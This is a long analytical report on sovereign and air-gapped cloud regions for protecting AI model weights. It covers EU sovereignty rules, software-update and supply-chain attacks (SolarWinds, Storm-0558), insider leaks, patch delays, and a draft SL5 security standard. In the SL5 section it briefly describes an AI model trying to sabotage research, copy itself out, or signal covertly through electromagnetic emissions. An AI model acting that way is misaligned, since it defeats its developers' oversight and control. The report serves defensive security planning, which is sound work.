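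heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* noted that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, had not yet tested disconnected operation when the cloud opened. Nine months later, on October 24, 2026, Amazon ran its own test. It cut the region off from the AWS Global Network, its private backbone, for several hours, and traffic went over the public internet instead. It also switched off the system that carries limited operational data out of the region. AWS told ETN that customers' applications ran normally throughout and that their private lines into the region kept working.

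AWS calls this the first public technical exercise to show that a sovereign cloud region can run independently. It is good evidence that the region doesn't rely on Amazon's infrastructure outside the EU for its minute-to-minute operation, because a hidden call to a server in Virginia would probably have shown up within hours.

The disconnection exercise is much weaker evidence about a hostile cut-off. The region stayed on the internet, so the exercise didn't create an air gap. It ended long before a lack of security patches or spare parts would have mattered. Amazon also planned the disconnection and reported the result itself, whereas in a real conflict its American management might be ordered not to help. The source-code replica is meant for that situation, but a disconnection of a few hours gives the European staff no reason to use it.

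### American software under a European owner

Microsoft sells several kinds of sovereign cloud. Its Sovereign Public Cloud adds controls to the existing European regions of commercial Azure. According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft says that data stays in Europe under European law, that European personnel control operation and access, and that customers fully control encryption. Microsoft still owns and runs the service, and there is no separate partition as there is in Brandenburg. A Sovereign Private Cloud instead runs Microsoft's software on the customer's premises.

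Microsoft also licenses its software to partner clouds with European owners. Bleu, in France, belongs to the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini. Delos Cloud, in Germany, belongs to the software company SAP and is meant for public administration. Both offer Azure and Microsoft's office software from data centers that the European company controls.

S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense and technology group Thales, follows the same idea, running Google Cloud's services on dedicated local infrastructure. Thales is now copying the model in Germany, according to The Register's *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud*. A new company there, with local staff and legally and operationally independent of Google, opened its service in preview and aimed for general availability by the end of 2026.

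Under this arrangement, if Washington served a CLOUD Act order on Google for data held by S3NS, Google could answer that it has no control over that data, provided the separation works as described. The Register still reports doubts about whether S3NS is entirely free of the act. One possible reason is that the European owners also do business in the United States, and the act applies to providers under American jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company with enough business there.

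A European provider can also write its own cloud software. Outscale, which belongs to the French software company Dassault Systèmes, runs its services on its own management system. No American company can then withdraw that system's license or tamper with its updates, although the processors and GPUs it runs on still mostly come from American designers. The drawback is a smaller engineering organization and usually fewer services.

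European ownership doesn't put data beyond every foreign court either. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* describes a provider that received a foreign production order even though its headquarters and data were in the EU. To avoid such orders entirely, a provider would have to stay out of the countries that might issue them, but most large cloud companies want customers there.

### Who counts as sovereign

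France has the most demanding established rules. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants a qualification called SecNumCloud to individual cloud services. Most of the requirements concern ordinary security, but version 3.2, from 2022, also restricts who may own and operate the service:

- The provider must have its headquarters in an EU member state.
- No single entity from outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such entities together may hold no more than 39 percent.
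- The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, and administer the service from there.
- A supplier from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep operating the service on its own.

The ownership limits rule out Amazon's European cloud as it stands, no matter how well Amazon separates its staff and technology. They do allow licensed software, and S3NS gained the qualification in December 2025. France has therefore accepted American code in a sovereign service, as long as Americans neither own nor operate the service.

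The European Commission took a more graded approach when it went shopping for its own cloud services in 2025. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework judges an offer on eight criteria, among them ownership, exposure to foreign law, control of operations, the supply chain and the technology itself. For each, it assigns one of five levels:

- SEAL-0: companies from outside the EU have exclusive control, and foreign law governs the service.
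- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce.
- SEAL-2: EU law applies and is enforceable, though important foreign dependencies remain.
- SEAL-3: European companies have substantial influence, and foreign control is marginal.
- SEAL-4: the service is under complete EU control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts to four consortia made up mostly of European providers, according to digital-magazin.de.

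The Commission now wants to write a similar scale into law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal of June 3, 2026, contains a "cloud sovereignty framework" for most providers that serve the public sector. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) expects it to be one of the main points of conflict when the Parliament and the member states negotiate. The proposal has four "Union assurance levels", which should not be confused with the SEAL levels. digital-magazin.de summarizes them, along with the share of government data that the Commission expects at each:

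| Union assurance level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centers | 70 percent |
| 2 | No non-EU state can switch the service off remotely | 20 percent |
| 3 | Headquarters and control in the EU, and staff with European nationality | 9 percent |
| 4 | Requirements that extend to hardware | About 1 percent, by subtraction |

Going by this summary, an Amazon-owned cloud could not easily reach level 3, but it could compete for the 90 percent of government data at the two lower levels if it convinced assessors that it has no remote off switch. Digital-magazin.de reports that the German news site netzpolitik.org also thinks American companies could still compete.

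None of this was law at the end of 2026. The Parliament and the Council of member states both have to approve the act. On November 11 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, van Lanschot and the Spanish conservative Diego Solier, presented a draft report with their proposed changes. The draft is not yet the Parliament's position. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* gave December 1 as the date for the committees to debate it.

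The two negotiators fear that the Commission's version would allow "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", so they want common standards and accredited auditors across the EU. They also want private operators in critical sectors, such as energy, to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Opposition comes mostly from outside the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some companies and groups consider the proposal discriminatory.

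### Is separation enough if Amazon still owns the company?

Amazon argues that a court order to its American parent company is useful only if somebody there can carry it out. AWS says nobody outside the EU has access to the European cloud's restricted data. Even the staff in Brandenburg cannot read the memory of a customer's machine, because the Nitro System provides no way to do it. Customers can also keep their encryption keys outside AWS. The people who would have to help with a request are subject to EU law, and under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order for personal data is not automatically recognized. AWS promises to challenge any request that conflicts with EU law.

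AWS also says that since July 2020, when it began reporting the figure, it has not disclosed to the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. That record is reassuring about routine requests, but it can't show what would happen if AWS fought an important order and lost.

Critics point out that Amazon can change the arrangements this case relies on. Under German law, the owner of a GmbH can give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them. The directors may refuse an unlawful instruction, but the owner can look for replacements who read the law differently. An advisory board with two independent members could object, but it has no obvious means of stopping the owner.

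Control of the code is the harder problem, because global AWS teams still develop the services that the European staff operate. InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) collects questions from online commenters, including whether anyone has audited the software for back doors and what would prevent a remote shutdown on the US government's orders. Some commenters noted that the team behind the Nitro hypervisor works in Berlin. That would mean one sensitive component comes from Europe, but the rest of the software would still come from elsewhere. An update containing a back door would arrive through the normal channel with a valid signature, and the European staff would have to find the back door in a very large body of code before installing the update.

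Each side is right about a different kind of pressure. Amazon's separation would probably hold against an ordinary criminal warrant for data on a customer's virtual machines, especially if the customer kept its own keys. A CLOUD Act warrant requires a company to hand over data it already controls, not to rewrite a hypervisor. If an American government were prepared to direct Amazon's management, or to ban Amazon from supplying Europe, the staff rules and German subsidiaries would cause delays and create legal obstacles, but ownership would matter in the end. A customer's choice between Amazon's model and a European-owned one should therefore depend on which kind of pressure it thinks is likely.

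The customer's own encryption keys help less with AI training than with storage. An encrypted copy of the weights on a disk is useless without the key, but chips work on unencrypted weights during training. An AI company would then rely on the claim that the provider's hardware and firmware keep operators out.

### A foreign court and a foreign hacker

The different models achieve different separations:

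| Type | Network | Control plane and identity | Staff | Ownership and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | No; on the internet, though it can run without Amazon's backbone | Yes; own partition, IAM and billing | Yes; EU residents, moving to EU citizens | Partly; German companies that Amazon owns |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | No | No; part of commercial Azure | Partly; European personnel control access, by Microsoft's claim | No; Microsoft owns and runs it |
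| S3NS, Bleu and Delos | No, in normal use | Yes; the European operator runs its own copy | Yes | Largely; European owner, American license |
| European provider with its own software | Usually no | Yes | Yes, if the provider hires accordingly | Yes, apart from its business abroad |

Hardly any of these services is air-gapped, because customers want to reach them from ordinary offices. An air gap would also do little against the threat they address, a court order, since the provider's staff could still comply by going to the machines in person.

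State hackers don't need jurisdiction over a provider to attack it. If they know of a flaw in AWS's hypervisor, it probably exists in both the Virginia and Brandenburg regions, since both run AWS's software. The same is true of S3NS, which runs Google's software. A European provider with its own software avoids these shared flaws but has flaws of its own, and perhaps fewer people looking for them.

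Governments sometimes judge a cloud service's security separately from its ownership. In September 2026, AWS announced that NATO had approved its services for information marked NATO Restricted in every member state, following an evaluation by Spain's national cryptology center (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). Restricted is the lowest of NATO's classification levels, so the approval is modest, but it went to a company that could not meet France's ownership rules. SecNumCloud covers both security and ownership in one qualification, although who owns a service does not make it more resistant to the attackers in RAND's SL5.

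How much a developer would gain from placing its model weights in a sovereign cloud also depends on where it is based. A European AI company could reduce the risk that an American order cuts off its training. An American company would gain much less, because the US government could order it to hand over its weights or stop its work, whatever cloud it used. The company would also be putting its most valuable property under the jurisdiction of a second set of governments and courts.

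Almost no training capacity is documented in these clouds. AWS offers open-weight models through its Bedrock service in the European cloud, so the region can run finished models. But Amazon has not published how many GPUs or Trainium chips it has there, and its €7.8 billion investment covers the whole project. There are no published figures for frontier-scale training clusters at S3NS, Bleu or Delos either.

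The EU's plans for large-scale training mostly do not involve these products. In February 2025 the Commission announced "AI gigafactories", very large data centers for frontier models, but in November 2026 the tender was still open, according to digital-magazin.de. Political enthusiasm has since cooled. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for European computing capacity to protect national security, but argued that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to benefit from it.

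## What do isolated regions still depend on, and how have such dependencies failed?

An isolated region can have its own control plane, identity system and staff, but engineers elsewhere still write its software and factories elsewhere make its chips. It needs new code and parts for as long as it runs. An attacker who can't reach the region over a network can try to hide malicious code or hardware in those deliveries, or recruit someone who works inside.

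### The path of one update

Google's *Security* gives the fullest public account of how a software fix gets from a Google engineer to an air-gapped installation of GDC, Google's packaged cloud. The fix might, for example, correct a flaw in the software that runs virtual machines.

The engineer submits the change to a version control system, which keeps a history of all the code. A second person must review the change before the system accepts it. An automated pipeline then builds the release by turning source code into files that computers can run. Google isolates each build and makes it "hermetic", meaning that it uses only inputs declared in advance. The pipeline tests the result and scans it for known vulnerabilities. Google says that no individual has unilateral access to this process.

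Google signs the finished release and publishes it in a secure location. The infrastructure operators, who run the installation's hardware and system software, download the files, check them and move them into the air-gapped network. Each release comes with a list of its software components, so operators can look for problems such as a library with a known flaw.

Google's *Update and patch device* explains that operators of GDC's portable appliance transfer update files from Google's online storage to an upgrade machine. Such a machine handles files from the internet that will later enter the air-gapped system. If malware on it altered an update, the signature check should fail, but the malware might also cross separately on the same drive. Google cites research by its security subsidiary Mandiant that advanced groups such as APT-30 have been able to compromise air-gapped networks since 2005.

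Oracle sends update packages to its Isolated Regions either through a cross-domain solution or "out-of-band", which presumably means on physical media. Its 2024 datasheet says a region can work without a persistent connection between Oracle's network and the cross-domain solution. Some regions may therefore have such a connection, and their isolation depends on how well the cross-domain solution inspects the data passing through it.

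*Importing Updates into an Air-Gapped Network*, by Everfox, a company that makes cross-domain solutions, describes using one to import Windows updates and other companies' patches. Inspection works less well on software than on documents. A device can rebuild a text file without any active content, but an update consists of active content that the region has to run. The device can check where the update came from, whether its format is valid and whether it matches known malware, but it is unlikely to recognize a new back door.

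In the last step, installation, GDC's operators write configuration changes as code, and several people must review and approve each one. Google tests releases before it ships them, but some faults still get through. In its notes for version 1.16.2, released in July, Google (2026) warns of errors during upgrades from version 1.15.2 or later. A careful operator would try each release on a spare installation first, though this takes extra hardware and time.

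Amazon and Microsoft have published much less about how updates reach their classified regions. AWS probably uses code from its ordinary pipeline there too, because writing a second version of every service would be very expensive.

### What a signature proves

A provider signs a release by combining the file's checksum with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and the signer had the secret key.

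Like a matching checksum, a valid signature doesn't prove that the original code was harmless. It also doesn't prove that the person who used the signing key was authorized to use it, and attackers have exploited both weaknesses.

**SolarWinds, 2020.** SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Hackers broke into the company in 2019 and planted a tool on the server that built Orion. Whenever the server started a build, the tool swapped in a source file containing a back door, then restored the original, so programmers who looked at the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compromised builds and began distributing them in March 2020. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

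Up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised version of SolarWinds' Orion software. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers over the internet, and the attackers then chose which victims to pursue. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that they went on to compromise. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, after finding that it was a victim itself.

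A separate control plane would not have stopped the malicious Orion update, because customers' own administrators installed it on their own networks. An air gap would not have kept the update out either, if the region used Orion. It would probably have prevented the theft that followed, because the back door needed instructions from outside and a way to send data back. Malicious code meant to corrupt a training run or destroy saved weights would not need an outside connection, because its author could write the instructions in advance and it would not have to send data back.

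Google's hermetic builds and second reviewer address parts of this attack. A build that accepts only declared inputs makes it harder to swap in a file unnoticed, and review makes it harder for one dishonest programmer to add a back door openly. Someone who controlled the build system itself could still get around the restriction on inputs. The component list wouldn't help much, since a back door inside a legitimate component isn't listed separately.

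**The Microsoft signing key, 2023.** Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, obtained a key from 2016 that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A server accepts a login token as proof that a user has already logged in. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, should have rejected tokens signed with that key, but it accepted them because of a flaw in how it checked tokens. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the US Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account".

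The attackers read mail at 22 organizations and affected more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. Those affected included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers entered mailboxes from May 2023, but Duo reports that the operation may have started in 2021, when the group compromised a device. When the board published its report in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had stolen the key.

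CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* traces the intrusion to Microsoft's operational and strategic decisions. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the board's conclusion that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. This matters for isolated regions because Microsoft also supplies Azure's classified clouds, and running them on separate hardware does not give them a separate engineering culture.

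A separate identity system would very likely have stopped this attack. A region that trusts only its own keys would reject a token signed with a key from the commercial cloud, provided its software checked the signature against those keys. An air gap would also have helped, since hackers on the internet couldn't have reached the region to present the token. GDC creates a private root certificate authority for each installation by default, so certificates forged in one installation shouldn't work in another.

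The key that signs software updates is harder to confine to one region. A provider that ships the same release to all its customers presumably signs it with the same key, or a small set of keys. Someone who stole a signing key could sign a malicious update that every region would accept, though they would still have to insert it into the provider's deliveries.

### Chips, firmware and spare parts

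Each server contains firmware, the low-level software that runs inside its components and starts before the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of all the software that runs on top of it. GDC's updates include firmware as well as updates for storage appliances and network devices, so one delivery contains code from several companies. The region's operators can check that the delivery arrived intact, but they probably don't have the source code for most of the code in it.

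GDC's hardware also comes from outside manufacturers. Google buys it from vetted partners and has it assembled into racks at approved regional centers, where everyone who handles it has passed a background check. A dedicated team reviews "select high risk" hardware and firmware components, which is a sensible use of scarce expertise but implies that other components get less scrutiny. Trusting the GPUs is particularly hard to avoid because they process unencrypted weights.

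This dependence continues after the region opens because parts fail and need replacing. A large training cluster needs a steady supply of GPUs, drives and network equipment, and someone could tamper with any new part in transit. Failed parts that leave the region are also a risk, because a broken drive may still hold saved weights. Each GDC drive encrypts its contents with its own key, so a discarded drive is nearly useless without that key. Many classified facilities destroy old drives. A developer could do the same, but then the manufacturer couldn't examine the failed part.

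### Experts on the outside

An isolated region's staff didn't write the software they run, so they need the vendor's help with some problems. Google tells GDC's operators to look up error codes in the documentation first, but it has shipped outdated documentation with the product, a problem it fixed in version 1.16.2. Users of a connected cloud can check the documentation online, but an isolated region may have only the copy that came with the release.

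If the operators still need help, they have to send some information out. Google tells them to remove sensitive data from logs, configurations and performance measurements first, and supplies a default list of sensitive keywords. A keyword list can catch names and addresses, but it may miss more general clues. For example, the logs of a training cluster could reveal how many chips a model uses or how its developers split the work among them.

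Outside help arrives as advice, commands or new software, and someone inside the region has to act on it. That work can require a lot of authority. Google's *Modify system artifacts* explains that staff must open a ticket to get privileged diagnostic access on GDC's appliance. One of the roles involved can read and write everything in the store of software images, so someone in that role who followed bad advice could replace a program that the system will later run.

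ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people who handled the data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired cleared Americans as "digital escorts". An engineer abroad described a task and supplied the commands, and the escort entered them into the government system. According to ProPublica, escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge the engineers' requests.

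These systems held sensitive but unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. ProPublica showed that the arrangement created an opening for espionage or sabotage, but did not show that anyone had used it. The opening was large because Chinese law gives officials there broad authority to collect data. Microsoft said it had told the government about the practice, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

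Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access those systems. The Pentagon then ordered an audit and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September the Pentagon banned technology vendors from using personnel based in China on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

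The ban left some issues unresolved. ProPublica found that Microsoft had used similar escorts in GCC, a cloud for other parts of the government. The company declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts.

Neither a separate control plane nor an air gap would have solved this problem. The escorts held valid permissions, so a separate identity system would have approved their commands. An air gap would have slowed the exchange and ended any live view of the system, but a cleared operator could still carry in an outside engineer's script and run it without understanding it. The region needs people inside who know enough to refuse harmful commands or scripts.

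### Monitoring, and the people inside

A commercial cloud provider sees attacks on many customers and can use what it learns from one to protect the others. An air-gapped region can't send its logs to the provider's security teams as events happen, so its own staff have to watch for attacks, using tools that came in with earlier updates. New malware definitions also arrive through the update path, so staff may learn of a new kind of attack weeks after everyone else.

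For this work GDC includes commercial products such as Splunk, which collects and searches security logs, Tenable Security Center, which looks for vulnerabilities, and Trellix, which looks for malicious activity on individual machines. These tools need broad access to be useful, as did SolarWinds' Orion, and that access made Orion an attractive way for hackers to get into so many networks. An air-gapped GDC region therefore contains software of the type those hackers exploited, from more than one supplier.

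Staff on site can notice things the provider misses. The State Department, one of the victims of the 2023 email breach, detected it first and alerted Microsoft. But attackers can also get in through the staff, and a region that keeps outsiders away depends more on the people it admits.

Jack Teixeira was an information technology specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. His job was to maintain systems, and he used his access to read intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his work. Starting in 2022, he posted their contents to small groups on Discord, a chat service, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed pages. Some of the documents spread to larger sites, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

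Teixeira's leak exposed hundreds of pages of classified material, including assessments of the war in Ukraine. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors knew about his suspicious behavior but did not report all of it. They had seen him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

The documents were already on classified networks with their own identity systems and no connection to the internet, but neither separation stopped him. Narrower permissions could have stopped him, as could a supervisor who acted on the first warning.

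Model weights are much harder for an insider to smuggle out than training methods. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is too much to copy by hand or photograph. An insider would need to get a storage device past the guards or use a corrupted transfer process. But a researcher can memorize an important idea about training or write it on a sheet of paper, and a competitor who learned it might not need the weights.

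On GDC, infrastructure operators normally have no access to customers' data, but the customer's platform administrator can explicitly grant it in an emergency. If the identity system breaks, operators can get in from secured workstations, but several people must approve, the system records the operators' actions, and the access keys change afterward. Unencrypted emergency credentials stay offline in a safe. These controls would limit a lone insider much better than Teixeira's employer did. They would do less against two people working together, or against an administrator whose normal duties include reading the weights.

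### What it costs to wait

Every step of the update path takes time, although most security advice tells people to install patches quickly. Part of the delay can be measured from Google's release notes, which give the version number of the Rocky Linux operating system image in each release. That number appears to be the date the image was built.

In five GDC releases from one winter, the gap between that date and the release ranged from 19 to 71 days. On December 22, Google (2025) released version 1.13.14 with an image 19 days old and version 1.14.11, from a newer product line, with an image 61 days old. The gap was 47 days for the January 26, 2026 release and 65 days for the February 20 release. It reached 71 days in version 1.15.3, which Google (2026) released on March 19 with fixes for 50 listed vulnerabilities.

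These figures cover only the time before Google published the release. Operators then had to download it, carry it into the region and install it. Under Google's *Software support and deprecation policy*, operators should install a new minor version, which adds features, within 60 days, and normally within 120 at the latest. They must install patch versions as soon as possible, with no fixed deadline. They may skip a patch version to catch up but must install every minor version in order, so a region that falls behind has more work to do before it is current.

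In an unusually bad case, a fix that took 71 days to reach a release and arrived only in a minor version could therefore be more than six months old when an operator installed it at the deadline. Google also publishes hotfixes between releases. One for version 1.16.2 reduced the size of downloads and uploads by letting operators load only the differences between packages.

New features take longer to arrive. GDC 1.16.2 came out in July 2026 and used version 1.32 of Google's software for managing clusters on physical servers. Google had released version 1.32 in May 2025, and other customers could already use version 1.35. By late August, Google fully supported only versions 1.34 to 1.36 in its ordinary product.

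An old version can still receive patches. The public list ends the older 1.30 line with patch 1200 in August 2025, but GDC's March 2026 release contains patch 1700 of the same line. Google evidently kept fixing that line for air-gapped customers after it had stopped for everyone else, so security fixes lag less than features do.

The other providers publish less. Oracle advertises "infrequent patching" as a convenience for its Isolated Region but gives no interval. Microsoft publishes feature differences for Azure Government, its unclassified government cloud, but tells customers to ask their account team about its air-gapped clouds.

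Some of these delays would directly affect an AI developer's work. GDC 1.16.2 fixed a fault that stopped customers from creating two types of GPU machine on newly prepared servers. Affected customers had to find a workaround or wait for the release. Google also requires platform administrators to set aside maintenance windows for updates, and a team in the middle of a long training run would have a strong reason to postpone an update.

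Despite these drawbacks, isolation greatly reduces the number of people who can attack. ProPublica reports that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software by July 7, 2025, the day before Microsoft released a patch. The hackers soon found a way around the patch. They attacked servers that they could reach over the internet, so a SharePoint server in an air-gapped region could have gone unpatched for months and still been out of their reach.

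The advantage shrinks once an attacker gets inside, or breaks into a classified network that connects to the region. Google's release notes are public and name the vulnerabilities that each version fixes. An intruder who learned which version a region was running could use them to identify many of its unpatched flaws.

Waiting to install an update can protect a region, because other customers may discover a problem with it first. But in the SolarWinds attack, nearly nine months passed between the first compromised releases and their discovery, more than twice Google's 120-day limit. A region that waited the full 120 days would still have installed the back door.

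On balance, isolation is worth its drawbacks for weights that attackers could otherwise reach from the internet. This is less clear when the attacker is an intelligence service that can place an employee at a supplier or inside the region, because once it gains access, it can exploit any unpatched flaw.

### Routes closed, narrowed and left open

The table assumes an air-gapped region with its own control plane and identity system, vetted staff, and no live support connection.

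| Attack route | Effect of isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack from the internet | Closed | The attacker has no network path to the region |
| Stolen commercial-cloud password or signing key | Closed, if the region trusts no outside identity provider | The region's identity system rejects it |
| Attack through a connected classified network | Narrowed | Fewer people can reach that network, but its users can reach the region |
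| Known flaw without a patch | Narrowed | Fewer attackers can reach the flaw, but it may stay open longer |
| Back door in a signed update, used to steal weights | Narrowed | The code gets in but needs a way to send data out |
| Malicious code in a signed update, used for sabotage | Left open | The code can act without outside contact |
| Tampered chip, firmware or spare part | Left open, apart from supplier checks | The region can't make its own hardware |
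| Harmful advice from outside support | Narrowed | An operator must carry it in and run it, but may not understand it |
| Insider who copies the weights | Narrowed | Two terabytes need a device or an approved transfer |
| Insider who remembers or photographs training methods | Left open | A person can carry out a small amount of information unnoticed |

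## How close do isolated regions come to the highest security level for model weights?

America's classified cloud regions already provide much of the network, building and staff security that SL5 requires, and in a few respects they probably exceed it. They fall short on the controls closest to the weights. No provider documents a separate inner network for weights, a fixed limit on how much data can leave that network, or AI chips that can block access by the servers they are installed in.

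These demands come from version 0.1 of the draft standard, which is dated March 2026 and labeled preliminary. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a colleague credited only as Guy wrote it. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology (IST). According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project wants American AI labs to be able to put SL5 into effect within three to six months of deciding to. The draft is meant to make that possible by 2028 or 2029.

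The draft's acknowledgments include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. Nobody is obliged to follow the draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, so a region that met every requirement would still need many other controls to reach SL5.

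### The attacker and the defenses

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access that its state has built up over decades. The standard is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, because rival states would then have the most to gain from theft or sabotage.

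The draft aims to protect research, software, training data and model outputs as well as weights. It also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specifically for such models.

The defense starts with two networks, one inside the other. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites, including city offices, and developers use it for research, training and internal deployment. The inner one consists of Weight Enclaves, the only places where anyone may use protected weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility, which limits its size, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media.

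Engineers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave. They have to test and sign every program before it goes in. The draft's main concession to research speed is to let AI models elsewhere in the SL5 Network run experiments they have written themselves, on confined machines and without full human review.

Everything on the SL5 Network has to sit in rooms built to an applicable part of ICD 705. These rooms have soundproof walls, normally no windows, and no wireless devices. Only authorized staff can enter, through a pair of interlocking doors. Servers in the enclaves that process protected models need shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. A state's spies can read information from such signals, and the authors suggest that an advanced model might use them to communicate covertly.

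Two people who have passed the draft's highest level of private vetting must be in these rooms at all times. Sensitive operations on weights need approval from two people. Where a cable links two sites, the developer must install at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The hardest requirements concern the AI chips. In an ordinary server, the host (the main processor and its operating system) controls the AI chip and can read much of its memory. An SL5 chip would itself control which parts of its memory the host can read. It would also hold its own cryptographic keys, encrypt what it sends to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

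### Compared with a classified region

The finished SL5 standard is supposed to build on IL6, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to map SL5 onto IL6 in later versions. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned web page that still has placeholders, lists CNSSI 1253, a set of controls for national security systems, among the controls that IL6 adds to the civilian baseline. Little is public about IL6 or the providers' classified regions, so everything in the right-hand column of the comparison below is inference.

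| Draft SL5 requirement | IL6 and classified regions | What SL5 would add (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connection | IL6 regions connect only to SIPRNet (documented); customers reach AWS's Top Secret regions from their own networks (AWS's claim) | Cuts off the wider classified networks and their users |
| Weight Enclave in a single facility | No provider describes one; Amazon and Microsoft spread regions over several data centers (their claim) | A new inner network |
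| Only tested, signed code near weights; no interactive coding | Google's IL6 service includes an environment for writing and testing models (documented); other customers probably run code of their choice (inferred) | Much tighter limits on the customer's own engineers |
| Hardware limit on outbound data | Cross-domain solutions inspect transfers (documented); no fixed limit on volume (inferred) | A ceiling that holds even if inspection fails |
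| ICD 705 construction | Microsoft's Top Secret buildings meet ICD 705 (Microsoft's claim); Amazon's probably do too (inferred); Secret sites need approval for Secret work (documented) | Little at Top Secret, more at Secret |
| Shielded racks | Some protection against emissions at Top Secret sites (inferred); no public record of shielded racks | Shielding around the servers as well as the room |
| Two people present, and two approvals for weight operations | Google requires several approvals for emergency access (documented); staff probably don't always work in pairs (inferred) | Constant pairing |
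| Private vetting of staff | Cleared US citizens operate Azure's Secret cloud (Microsoft's claim) | Nothing; a government clearance goes further |
| Two makes of network encryptor | Government contractors can use NSA-certified models (documented); use of two makes in series is unknown | Protection against a flaw in one make |
| Chips that shut out their host | AWS blocks its operators from customers' machines in its commercial cloud (AWS's claim), and probably in classified regions (inferred); chips there still depend on the host (inferred) | New chips |

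The classified regions are stronger in several rows. Thiergart and colleagues describe the vetting in their draft as the closest a private company can get to a government clearance. They require network encryptors validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment, but acknowledge that the NSA-certified models available to government contractors meet a higher standard. Under the draft, a company's own security chief can certify its rooms, whereas the government accredits Top Secret facilities.

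Other requirements in the draft go further than existing rules. For example, the draft requires a hardened, alarmed conduit for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure rooms, even when it is encrypted. The rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence require one only for cables carrying unencrypted traffic.

A developer could ask the provider of a classified region to add some of the missing protections by contract, such as a dedicated building, shielded racks and staff who work in pairs. The developer couldn't get SL5 chips, because nobody sells them yet.

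### A limit on what can leave

The outbound limit is the most unusual of the draft's requirements. Most defenses against theft rely on distinguishing attackers from legitimate users, but a hardware limit on an enclave's outbound line restricts everyone, so it still works when an attacker has valid credentials and the monitoring has failed.

Suppose an enclave holds a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. A full copy is 8 trillion bits. Models produce text in tokens, each a short word or part of one, taking up about four bytes. The table shows what three limits would allow.

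| Outbound limit | Time to send the weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3,100 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million |

At 1 megabit per second, the enclave could still answer many researchers at once, but a thief would need three months to move the weights into the outer SL5 Network. The thief would then still have to get them across the air gap.

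These figures assume that the thief uses the line's full capacity without interruption and can't compress the weights. A thief who compressed each weight to half a byte would need about 46 days, as would one who broke into two enclaves holding the same model and took half from each. A thief who used only a tenth of the line's capacity to avoid notice would need two and a half years.

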